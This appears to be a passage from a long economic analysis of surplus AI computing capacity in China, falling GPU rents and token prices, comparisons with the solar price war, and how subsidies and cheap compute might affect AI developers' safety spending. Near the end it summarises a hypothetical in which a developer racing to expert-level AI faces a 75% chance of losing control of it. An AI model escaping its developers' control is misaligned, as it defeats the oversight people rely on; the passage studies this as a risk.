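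Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* summarises further mismatches that Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, described at a conference in the city in November 2026. Customers are in places that lack electricity rather than where it is cheap. Chips are also scarce at busy hours and idle at others, partly because operators charge the same price all day.

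In some cases, the chip shortage itself leaves data-centre space idle. Huxiu describes a new hall in western China, built for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, where equipment fills less than 20% of the space. Chinese companies want about 4.2 million domestic AI chips a year, 1.6 million more than SMIC can make, and American export controls limit what they can import. A developer can finish a building in under a year and then have to wait for chips. The hall may be mostly empty because chips are scarce, but it could equally be a site that no customer wants.

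Large customers are still renting new buildings quickly. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Chinese data centres, finds high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. Developers designed much of the older space for many small tenants, whereas AI companies want whole buildings with far more power. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the data centre capacity that developers have delivered in China and rents nearly all of that share.

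Projects in western China can also succeed. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has cheap power and is close to Beijing, and Huxiu lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Apple and Huawei among the companies that have gone there. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) describes data centres replacing potato farms around the city. Huxiu says that capacity there has grown more than tenfold in about a year, to 12.5 gigawatts, but this compares sites operating in 2025 with a 2026 total that includes planned sites, some of which may end up unused.

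Most of this idle capacity is mismatched, since demand is growing for chips, connections and locations that the idle centres do not offer. Whether the problem is a mismatch or a general surplus makes little difference to the owner of a bad site, whose chips will probably be obsolete before a customer arrives. It matters more to other countries, because chips that Chinese companies reject at home are unlikely to push down the price of renting computing abroad. Chinese companies are themselves renting computing abroad, which adds to demand there.

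### Beijing's response

In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and criticised officials who invest recklessly and leave others with the debts. Reuters reported that month that developers and local governments had cancelled more than 100 data centre projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. It also reported that the government was planning a national network to sell surplus computing power. According to The Strategist, Beijing has since repeated its 60% target and told cities not to add large data centres if their existing ones are less than half used.

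The rule on new construction could work better than the steel industry's capacity swaps, because it depends on use rather than on closing old plants. But local officials still report the usage figures, and giving away computing time can inflate them. A citywide average would also block a good new site because of bad old ones.

Local governments have tried to raise demand through vouchers, which several began offering in 2023. Beijing's city government budgets 100 million yuan a year and pays up to 30% of a company's computing costs, while Shenzhen budgets 500 million and pays up to 50%, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). At the 50% rate, Shenzhen's budget supports about 1 billion yuan of purchases. The 2.4 billion chip-hours that went unused in 2025 would cost 12 billion yuan even at an assumed 5 yuan an hour, so vouchers on this scale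 cannot fill the idle centres. According to The Strategist, Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu also offer better terms than poorer western cities such as Kunming, and these terms draw customers away from many of the places with the most spare capacity.

In November 2025 governments began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. The discount was meant to offset the extra electricity these chips use, so it is better evidence that they are inefficient, though The Strategist takes it as further evidence of weak demand. For a chip like those in Colossus, halving the price of power would reduce the full cost of an hour from 79 cents to 73 and the running cost from 12 cents to 6. The discount therefore mainly helps keep existing data centres switched on, and does little to make new ones profitable. Chinese chips use more power, so both of their costs would fall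 by more.

China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 gives officials another reason to build data centres. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, thinks Beijing wants them to use surplus wind and solar power in the west, where grid operators often have to turn generators off. But a data centre uses much less electricity when its chips are idle, so building more than are needed would do little to absorb the surplus. Private Chinese companies have been more cautious. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the leading American technology companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as China's four largest.

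### Who gains when the state pays for use

Subsidising the use of computing capacity does not necessarily help the users. Qian and colleagues model one company that owns a large AI model and two competing firms that adapt it for their own customers, as two legal software companies might. These firms pay the owner for training the model further on their data, and again each time a customer uses the result. The government pays part of the computing cost of the extra training.

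The model's owner charges less for training, so the firms adapting the model train more and their products improve. But better products attract more use, and the owner can charge a higher price for that use. Each firm also has to spend more on preparing data to keep up with the other. The owner always gains, and so do final customers, before counting the cost of the subsidy. The adapting firms lose if computing is expensive enough.

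The table gives two examples calculated from the model's equations. In both, the government pays half the computing cost, and the two cases differ only in how expensive computing is: the cost of training is *V*² or 8*V*², where *V* is the amount of data. (Base quality is zero, and the strength of price competition, the strength of quality competition and the cost of preparing data are all set to 1.)

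| Gain per 100 yuan of subsidy | Cheap computing | Expensive computing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the AI model | 79 | 57 |
| Firms that adapt it | 22 | −7 |
| Final customers | 68 | 42 |
| Total | 169 | 92 |

The total can exceed 100 because the owner's high prices had kept use too low before the subsidy. Qian and colleagues use a stricter test, calling a subsidy cost-effective only if customers alone gain more than it costs. Both examples fail this test. In the model, a subsidy passes only when computing and data preparation are cheap and the subsidy is not too generous.

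*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a subsidy can raise what users pay. In the paper's model, an AI developer may charge a low fee at first so that a business customer learns to use its AI model and is reluctant to switch later. A subsidy for each use increases current sales, which gives the developer more reason to charge a high fee from the start. In one illustration, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. If the subsidy prompts the developer to switch to the high fee, the customer's payment after the subsidy rises from 0.8 to 2.0, and use falls. In other conditions, the developer instead makes its AI model easier to adapt, and both developers, the customer and final users gain. The size of the price increase depends partly on the simplifying assumption that the fee can take only two values.

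Both models assume that the seller has some power over its price. Alibaba has that power while its chips are fully used, but a county centre with 80% of its chips idle does not. A voucher that companies can spend anywhere will therefore tend to go to the busiest suppliers and may raise their prices. A voucher valid only in local state-run centres leaves more of the benefit with the user and puts idle chips to use, but it steers companies to equipment they would otherwise avoid. Neither model covers grants for building data centres, which are closer to the entry subsidies that performed so badly in shipbuilding.

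### The data that would settle the question

Chinese sources use "utilisation" for several different things. Guancha and Zheng between them distinguish the following.

| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rack-up rate | Space that holds equipment | May be low because chips are unavailable |
| Power-on rate | Installed machines that are running | A machine can run without a customer |
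| Allocation rate | Chips assigned to customers | Customers may leave them unused |
| Chip utilisation | How hard running chips are working | Leaves out chips that are switched off |
| Effective training utilisation | Capacity left after faults and delays | Below 100% even in a good cluster |
| Commercial utilisation | Capacity that brings in orders and cash | Includes sales paid for with vouchers |

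National averages would not show whether subsidies left data centres idle. Researchers would need records of each site's chip type, opening date, location, owner, public support and hours sold, with full-price hours listed separately from free or discounted ones. They could then compare subsidised and unsubsidised centres of the same age with similar chips. Subsidies would be the likely cause if only the subsidised centres were empty, particularly if those centres had opened soon after a local government introduced the support. If both groups were equally empty, the likely causes would be poor chips or a general misjudgement of demand.

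The records would also have to cover several years. A new centre may need a year to install its chips and find customers, which could explain low use in its first months but not 30% use in its third year. Many of the centres from the 2023–24 boom will reach their third year in 2027.

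## Whether surplus leads to price wars: solar panels, chip rental and AI models

Surplus capacity lowers prices when its owners offer discounts to fill it and competitors have to match them. Chinese solar manufacturers have discounted this way since 2023. A data centre that sits idle costs its owner money but does not lower anyone else's prices. The two main prices in AI are the rent for a GPU and the token price that customers pay to use a model. For most of 2026, rents rose while token prices fell. In November, some rents began to fall as well.

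### Why owners keep selling at a loss

Suppose a company buys a GPU for $35,000 and rents it out 70% of the time for four years. That comes to about 24,500 hours, so the equipment costs $1.43 per hour rented. (The 67 cents estimated earlier for Colossus assumed six years of continuous use.) Electricity adds about 11 cents, which makes the full cost $1.54 an hour.

If a surplus pushes the rent down to 50 cents an hour, the company recovers only a third of its full cost. But it still earns 39 cents an hour more than it pays for electricity, or about $9,600 over the four years, and it would earn nothing with the chip switched off. It is better off accepting any rent above the 11 cents it pays for electricity, which is 93% below full cost. Competitors with idle chips face the same choice, so each can gain by slightly undercutting the others.

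The discounts can continue after a bankruptcy. If creditors sell the chip for $5,000, the new owner's full cost over the same number of hours is 31 cents an hour, so a rent of 50 cents is profitable.

The example leaves out several costs. Interest at 10% a year, on an average debt of half the purchase price, would add 29 cents to the full cost. It would not change the lowest rent worth accepting, because the company owes the interest whether or not the chip is running. Staff, repairs and rented space would raise that minimum, because the company stops paying for them if it closes. Zeoli's estimate of 40 cents an hour for running an older A100 includes space. At that running cost, rents could fall 78% below full cost before owners switched their chips off. Buildings and networking would also raise the full cost, while reselling the chip after four years would lower it.

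The example also ignores existing customers, who give a large owner a reason not to cut prices. An owner that rents out 900 chips at $1.50 an hour each and leaves 100 idle takes in $1,350 an hour. If it has to charge everyone $1.20 to rent out the last 100, revenue drops to $1,200. A newcomer with no customers has no existing revenue to lose by charging $1.20. Long contracts also slow a price war, since customers who have signed for five years keep paying the old price.

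### Solar's price war

Solar manufacturers slice polysilicon, a purified form of silicon, into wafers, which they turn into cells and assemble into panels. Polysilicon was scarce in 2022, and its price reached about 300 yuan a kilogram. The profits attracted private investors, and local governments helped them with land and loans. By the end of 2024, factories worldwide could make more than 1,100 gigawatts of panels a year. Annual installations had more than doubled in two years, but only to about 600 gigawatts.

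The price of polysilicon fell below 40 yuan in 2024, recovered in 2025 and then fell by 42% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Huxiu. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) reports that by late July the price was 30 to 32 yuan, less than the average cost of production, and that the solar industry was using only 40% to 60% of its capacity. Demand had also weakened. China installed 72 gigawatts of solar power in the first half of 2026, 66% less than a year earlier. Part of that drop reflects an unusually busy first half of 2025, when developers hurried to finish projects before China ended guaranteed prices for new solar power.

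Polysilicon plants have less room to cut prices than GPU owners. Making a kilogram of polysilicon takes more than 50 kilowatt-hours, so at 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour the electricity alone costs over 15 yuan, about half the July price. In the GPU example, electricity is 7% of full cost. A surplus of chips could therefore push rental prices much further below full cost before owners had a reason to switch them off.

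Of 26 listed solar companies that had published forecasts for the first half of 2026, 22 expected losses. Together the companies forecast losses of 18.3 to 21.4 billion yuan (about $3 billion). Tongwei, a large polysilicon producer, expected to lose more than 5 billion yuan, its worst result ever. *Top Chinese PV players’ combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports losses at every stage of production, from polysilicon to the glass that covers the panels. The price war had already led to job losses. Reuters calculated from company filings that five of the largest manufacturers cut about 87,000 jobs in 2024, or 31% of their workforce.

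### Pledges and cost rules

Eight leading polysilicon producers promised in August 2026 not to sell below cost, according to *Tongwei, GCL Tech, Daqo among eight polysilicon leaders to sign fair pricing* (Willis, 2026). Such a promise is hard to keep for the same reason that the price war started. A producer with a full cost of 40 yuan a kilogram and a running cost of 25 still earns 7 yuan more than its running cost on every kilogram it sells at 32. The industry's trade association had already set a reference price of 0.68 yuan per watt for panels but could not enforce it.

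Regulators have since defined "below cost". Rules that took effect in late July set one method of calculating costs at all four stages, from polysilicon to panels. A committee choosing a supplier can now reject a bid that is well below the benchmark if the bidder cannot explain it. New limits on energy use take effect in January 2027 and may force some plants to close. Caixin Global sees a shift in official priorities from adding capacity to disciplining the market. Traders at first expected the measures to work, and polysilicon futures rose 9% on 3 August to almost 36 yuan a kilogram.

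A minimum price does not bring in customers, however. While half the capacity stands idle, manufacturers may compete in other ways, such as by offering longer credit. The rules could also reduce the benefit buyers have had from the surplus.

That benefit is large. Panels cost about 2 yuan per watt in 2022 and around 0.7 yuan since 2024. Pakistan, where grid electricity is expensive and unreliable, imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024. But only a small part of the saving comes from selling at a loss. Chinese factories made 201 gigawatts of panels in the first half of 2026, so the forecast losses come to about 0.1 yuan per watt, less than a tenth of the fall in price since 2022. The rest came from better technology, the end of the polysilicon shortage and the loss of manufacturers' earlier profits. This estimate is rough because the losses include write-downs of old equipment and exclude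 unlisted companies. But it suggests that buyers would keep most of their gain even if the price war ended, as long as manufacturers have not cut quality to save money.

### Chip rents turn in November

GPU rents rose for most of 2026. Wong reports that some customers renewing multi-year contracts on older chips paid up to twice their original rate. Then, in the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reports that the rent fell from $15 to $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12, about what SpaceX charges large customers. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. SpaceX was offering them to others at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

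The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* then described a sudden excess of supply. The steepest fall in the table below comes from a Chinese summary of that article, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The other figures are from Wong, EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), Parekh's newsletter *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) and 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

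| Rent | Period in 2026 | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 12-month contracts | May to November | +22% | Wong |
| B200, smaller cloud companies | October to November | +10.9% | EconoTimes |
| B200, hourly rental | 8 to 24 November | −8.8% | 财联社 |
| B300, actual deals | Mid-October to late November | −24% | Parekh |
| B300 and GB300, contracts | October to November | −10% | 华尔街见闻 |
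| Some advanced chips, multi-year contracts | A few weeks | −30% to −40% | 财联社 |

Some of these figures conflict less than they seem to. If B200 rents averaged 100 in October, reached 116 on 8 November and then fell 8.8% to 106, they could still average about 111 for November. The monthly figure would then show an 11% rise even though rents had been falling for weeks. Rents have fallen most for the newest chips and the longest contracts, where they depend most on what buyers expect for 2027.

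SemiAnalysis does not think demand has weakened, 华尔街见闻 reports. In its view, large AI developers and cloud companies had taken almost all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, so hardly anyone was renting for less than three years, and the few deals made were at distorted prices. Now more capacity is becoming available. An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity for short-term rental before it has found customers. New American export rules have also left about 300 megawatts without tenants, because the foreign customers who rented it no longer can. Customers can already reserve up to 20,000 GB300 chips for use from February 2027.

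Other evidence points to weaker demand. 财联社 lists higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres as reasons AI companies want fewer chips. In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved, which would add to supply without any new construction (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). JPMorgan also forecast in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

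### Small clusters and large ones

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says rents are falling for clusters of up to about 5,000 GPUs that don't need fast connections between chips, but rising for large, closely connected clusters. In late November he added that the average rent SpaceX receives was still rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). In EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), the investor Gavin Baker agrees that large clusters are scarce, describing companies that can't find 1,024 or more GPUs even when they offer more than November's prices.

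Musk sells capacity and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia, so both gain if others believe chips are scarce. But Musk is also a buyer, and has publicly asked to rent GB300 chips that are already running so that SpaceX can keep its own Colossus 2 data centre for training. The H200s that Anthropic gave up fit his account less well, because SpaceX had to offer them at a discount even though they formed a large cluster of 50,000. The age of the chips may affect their price as much as the size of the cluster does.

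If Musk is right, small national clusters will open in the part of the market where rental prices are falling. The Abu Dhabi cluster of more than 4,000 chips is below his threshold, while Noetra's 27,500 chips are well above it.

None of these rents is close to the running cost. The discounted $5 for an H200 is more than three times the full cost in the example above, and SpaceX's new rent for small Blackwell clusters is no lower than the $10 that the Carnegie paper's model assumed for a profitable site. Owners who bought at high prices with borrowed money may be losing more than these comparisons suggest. But a price war, in which competitors repeatedly undercut one another and often sell below full cost, had not begun in chip rental by early December. SpaceX had removed a scarcity premium that small customers were paying.

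### Why token prices fell while rents rose

Token prices fell much earlier. In the summer OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its basic model, by 80% and that of Terra, the next model up, by 20%. According to IT之家's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), Terra then cost $2 per million tokens of input and $12 per million of output, less than the $3 and $15 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. OpenAI did not cut the price of its most capable model, and it raised the price of a faster version. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for its Sonnet 5 model.

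Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, blames the fall in token prices on cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, and on a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Chips are also becoming more expensive to rent, so he thinks lasting profits are unlikely soon. But lower token prices do not always mean lower profits. A developer can charge less without losing money if its model needs less computing for each token, though it can also sell below cost to win customers. The average price can fall even if no developer changes its prices, because customers may move to cheaper models.

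The average price can fall sharply when customers use more of the cheaper models, even if no developer cuts its prices. EconoTimes reports that paid use rose 79% from October to November while the average price fell 39%, so total spending rose by only 8%. Suppose customers bought 100 tokens at $1 each in October. If in November they bought another 100 at the same price and 79 from a cheaper model at 10 cents each, the average price would fall 40% to 60 cents and spending would rise 8%, almost exactly as reported. Two cheap models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, gained users in November. Some developers probably cut prices too, but it is impossible to tell from the average by how much.

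A single developer's prices are a better test, though the same problem can arise. According to Parekh, Anthropic's token prices fell 49% between late August and late November while B200 rents rose 48%. A company paying the market rent would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each hour of chip time to keep the same margin. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality of AI falls by 70% a year. Even if that fall came entirely from efficiency, a company would get only about 1.35 times as many tokens per hour after three months. So Anthropic's margins probably shrank, or its customers moved to its cheaper models. Its costs may have risen by less than 48%, because large developers rent much of their computing on long contracts.

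Investors care about customers' total spending. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI the most are slowing their spending the fastest. Spending grew by 40% in October, but growth of 8% a month, if it continued, would still multiply it by 2.5 in a year.

### Chinese price cuts as a test

Below-cost selling seems most likely in China, which has many competing developers and subsidised data centres, many of them idle. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) found that Chinese developers had cut prices by as much as 99% within six months. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May. In June, Tencent halved its cloud service's price for a model from another developer, MiniMax.

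Analysts cited in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) attribute the price cuts to companies discounting to win market share and to the falling cost of running models. *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (Global Times, 2026) stresses better technology, but also quotes an unnamed industry insider who says DeepSeek's price is approaching the cost of the electricity.

If the insider meant all of DeepSeek's tokens, the company would be losing a lot of money, because electricity is only a small part of full cost. But the lowest V4-Pro price in the article, 0.025 yuan per million tokens, is for input the model has already processed, which costs very little to serve again because DeepSeek can reuse stored results. New output takes much more computing, and DeepSeek charges more for it.

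DeepSeek has also published figures showing that a 75% price cut does not have to mean selling below running cost. In early 2025 it reported that serving its models for a day cost about $87,000 in GPU time, at a rent of $2 an hour, and would have earned $562,000 if every user had paid the full price of its most expensive model. A 75% cut would have reduced that revenue to about $140,000, still well above the cost of the GPUs. Actual revenue was much lower, because many people used the models free, and the cost figure excludes research and training. The figures also cover earlier models, not V4-Pro.

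DeepSeek's later pricing suggests that it was short of chips for part of the day. Since August it has charged half as much outside Chinese working hours, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). The discount helps it use chips that would otherwise be idle, but a company with chips idle all day would have little reason to charge more at busy times.

Not all Chinese developers compete on price. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs more than OpenAI's Terra. Moonshot also restricts large cloud companies from selling access to the model, although smaller organisations may run it themselves. Zhou describes at least one Chinese developer that charges a premium for capability.

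Subsidies can explain little of the Chinese cuts. Some local governments offer half-price electricity to data centres with Chinese chips. In the Colossus example, that discount would lower the full cost by about 8%, or about 13% if the chips used twice as much power. Neither is close to 75%. Vouchers reduce what some customers pay without changing the listed price. The idle county centres might have had more effect, but they lack the chips and connections that large developers want. The most likely explanation is a combination of efficiency and discounts to win customers. Nobody can say how much each contributed without knowing what DeepSeek now spends per token.

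Private companies can also sell below cost as a strategy. Xinhua reports that some in the industry think OpenAI is using its scale and its price cuts to put pressure on competitors that rent their computing and are not yet profitable. Investors who fund such losses affect prices in the same way as government production subsidies, for as long as they are willing to keep funding them.

### Gartner's estimate and the November market fall

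By autumn many investors doubted that AI would earn enough to pay for the data centres. The estimate they quoted most came from Gartner (2026) on 14 October. MacCarthy and Klaus compared Gartner's totals for spending and revenue, but Gartner's own revenue target includes a profit as well as the money spent. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

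The gap is so large partly because Gartner expects data-centre owners to receive no more than 30% of what customers spend on AI. The rest goes to companies selling models, applications and services. On that basis, $3.6 trillion for the owners implies total spending of about $12 trillion, and they would need 71% of it to reach $8.5 trillion. (Hong reports that total AI revenue will reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030", which fits only if that is the figure for 2030 alone.)

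Gartner does not expect owners to reach a 12% return before the end of 2032. It also warns that they may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030 if spending continues at its current pace. These estimates make heavy losses plausible, particularly for smaller cloud companies with no other business. They do not show that the data centres will be empty, because owners can rent out every chip and still lose money if rents are too low.

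AI shares fell sharply a few weeks later. MacCarthy and Klaus put the losses in early November at about $3 trillion. In the week ending 20 November, the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 10%, its worst week since March 2020. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) connects the fall to fears about AI profits, higher interest rates, the Democratic victories in the midterm elections and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has since returned. MacCarthy and Klaus think overinvestment mattered more than fear of regulation. They point out that AI shares were already falling in October, when CoreWeave lost 17% shortly after Gartner published its estimate.

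Share prices are weak evidence of a surplus, since they also respond to interest rates and politics. But lower share prices could push chip rents down in 2027, because a cloud company with debts to pay may accept a low rent if it cannot wait for a better one. Rents could then rise, because companies that find it harder to raise money will order fewer chips, and supply will be tighter in a year or two.

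### How much subsidies explain

Public money had little to do with any of these price changes. Rents rose for most of 2026, whereas a subsidised surplus would have lowered them. The three new sources of supply that 华尔街见闻 lists total about 3.9 gigawatts. Only 300 megawatts of that, or 8%, became available because of a government decision, which was an export restriction rather than a subsidy. State tax exemptions may have helped pay for some of the rest.

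Outside China, the state pays at most about 15% of the cost of new compute, even including tax relief. If owners passed all of that on to their customers, rents would fall by at most about 15%. Subsidies can have a larger effect if they add capacity in a market where buyers respond weakly to price. If they added 5% to capacity, and buyers rented only 5% more for every 10% cut in rent, rents would have to fall by about 10% to fill the extra chips. Either effect would matter to a cloud company with thin margins, but both are far too small to explain an 80% cut in a token price.

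Subsidies probably mattered more in solar, where local governments helped to build the factories and had reason to keep them open. But the polysilicon shortage of 2022 would have attracted too much private investment even without subsidies.

A price war driven by subsidies would look different from the AI market of 2026. Rents would fall and stay below full cost, and they would be lowest at sites with public support. Those sites would keep operating or expand while more efficient competitors without support closed. The clearest evidence would be a rent that no unsubsidised owner could accept. In the GPU example, an owner who pays the full price for electricity switches the chip off once the rent drops below 11 cents. If the government pays half the electricity bill, the owner can rent the chip out at 8 cents and still earn more than by switching it off. Token prices would then fall because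 computing had become cheaper, and they would fall most for developers that rent from supported sites.

Most of the sites that could start a price war, such as Noetra and the EU's gigafactories, are not open yet. If chip rental prices outside China and the Gulf collapse before these sites open, the sites will not be the main cause.

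## Whether cheap compute and thin profits reduce safety

AI developers use the same kinds of chips to make a model more capable and to test it or make it safer, so cheaper compute can increase either activity. A surplus of compute can also change what developers can afford, if it sets off a price war among them. Either effect could alter the safety margin, meaning the testing, safeguards, research and delay that a developer accepts beyond what immediate sales require.

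Falling chip rents reduce cloud companies' profits, but not necessarily AI developers' profits. Suppose a developer earns $100 million and spends $60 million of it on renting chips. If rents drop by 30%, the developer saves $18 million, so its profit falls only if its own prices drop by more than 18%. The cloud company that owns the chips loses that $18 million.

### What developers buy when compute is cheap

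Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model several developers racing to build a powerful AI system. Each buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ):

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *p* is the system's performance and *s* is the odds that its developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 10 mean ten to one, or a 91% chance of safety. *A* and *B* are how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* are how quickly results improve with more compute. When either is 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result. The parameter *θ* is how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety. If *θ* is negative, better systems are safer.

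A developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its share of total performance. With performance of 3 against a rival's 1, it wins 75% of the time. The winner gets a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer pays a cost *d*. In the main version of the model any developer can cause the disaster, so two developers with odds of 10 each have only an 83% chance (*σ*) of avoiding one. Each developer chooses its two amounts of compute to maximise

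*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

A developer pays for all the compute it uses for safety, but its rivals share the benefit because a disaster would hurt them too. Compute it uses to improve performance raises its own chance of winning and lowers theirs.

When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. This is because, under the first two equations, a developer that multiplies both kinds of compute by *c* changes its odds of safety by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold for *θ* is 1.

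| *θ* | Change in odds of safety if both kinds of compute quadruple | Risk of disaster at the original price | Risk at a quarter of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| 1 | × 1 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 2 | × 0.5 | 9.3% | 11.4% |

The two columns on the right show the equations' results for a race between two identical developers, for whom the loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize. The starting risk is an assumption and is the same in each row.

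The risk changes less than the odds in the second column might suggest, because developers expand performance and safety work by different amounts. When *θ* is 2 and the price falls by three-quarters, each developer buys 2.7 times as much compute for performance and 4.8 times as much for safety. The extra safety work still does not fully offset the added risk from the more capable system.

Public subsidies would have a much smaller effect. Even if they cut the price by 15%, the upper limit estimated earlier for the state's share outside China, the risk in the bottom row would rise only from 9.3% to 9.5%.

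### Subsidising one developer

Governments often support a national developer instead of lowering the price of compute for everyone. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Its rivals can no longer compete, so the developer can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of performance. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it intensifies the race while its rivals can still compete.

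The effect on safety also depends on which developer is subsidised. In one set of examples, one developer is twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and the government halves the price of compute for one or both of them. If *θ* is moderately high, the safest choice is to subsidise the leader, which then faces less competitive pressure. If *θ* is higher still, the safest choice is to subsidise neither. Helping the weaker developer is safer than helping the leader only when *θ* is low, so that safety requires giving up little performance. A programme that helps a national developer catch up with the leaders is therefore most dangerous where capable systems are hardest to make safe.

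In the model, a government should support the more cautious developer if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the cautious developer is only slightly more cautious, supporting it can make a disaster more likely, because the rival sacrifices safety to keep up. When developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to subsidise the less cautious one, because it may become more careful once it is ahead, and the cautious one will not sacrifice much safety to compete.

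The benefit of a very large subsidy depends on the prize being fixed. If a government wants the most capable system as soon as possible, its developer has a reason to keep spending on performance even after rivals have fallen behind.

### What the pricing model leaves out

The model also fixes the number of developers, whereas in reality cheap compute lets new ones enter and a price war may drive others out. Each developer decides only once, so it cannot respond later to a rival's progress or a near miss. Compute is the only input, although safety work also needs researchers and time. The equations are too complicated to solve in general, so Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on a computer for many combinations of parameters instead of proving them.

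Most importantly, nobody has measured *θ*, and without a value for it the model cannot show whether governments should want compute to be cheap or expensive. The paper cites research from 2022 in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, which might mean that safety keeps pace. But that research concerned chatbots and their answers, so it reveals little about whether developers could control a system capable of causing a disaster.

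### Customers or capability research

A developer can also increase its safety compute without buying more chips, by moving chips from other work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether they should come from customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. If they come from customers, service gets worse now, but progress stays on schedule. Taking them from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that researchers will no longer need once development is complete.

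The paper describes a hypothetical scenario in which a single developer takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts at everything. If the developer works at full speed, it has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI. A regulator wants to lower that risk without reducing the service customers would have received over that period by more than 11.5%.

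| Share of compute | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give it up, mostly early on | 50% | Over a third at first, then falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Capability research gives it up | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The timing of safety research makes a large difference because early research reduces the danger of everything that follows. It also takes less away from customers, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at the start.

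The last row is the best constant division if customers cannot use the chips that capability research eventually frees. Slowing research then harms them little, and completion is only about five weeks late. If customers could use all the freed chips immediately, every delay would harm them more, and it would be better to take compute from them now. This becomes the better choice once customers can use 63.5% of all compute after development is complete.

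These percentages depend on assumptions, including the 75%, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The choice between customers and research is sensitive to other assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute instead of 50%, slowing it becomes the better option whatever customers can use later. Gan notes that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more included free users, internal work and research, so research's share may have been above or below 64%.

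A surplus would make the choice easier. If chips are idle for lack of customers, a developer can run safety research on them for little more than the cost of the electricity. But spending more compute on safety brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model, doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so running it on idle chips could speed up the race.

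### Airlines and factories

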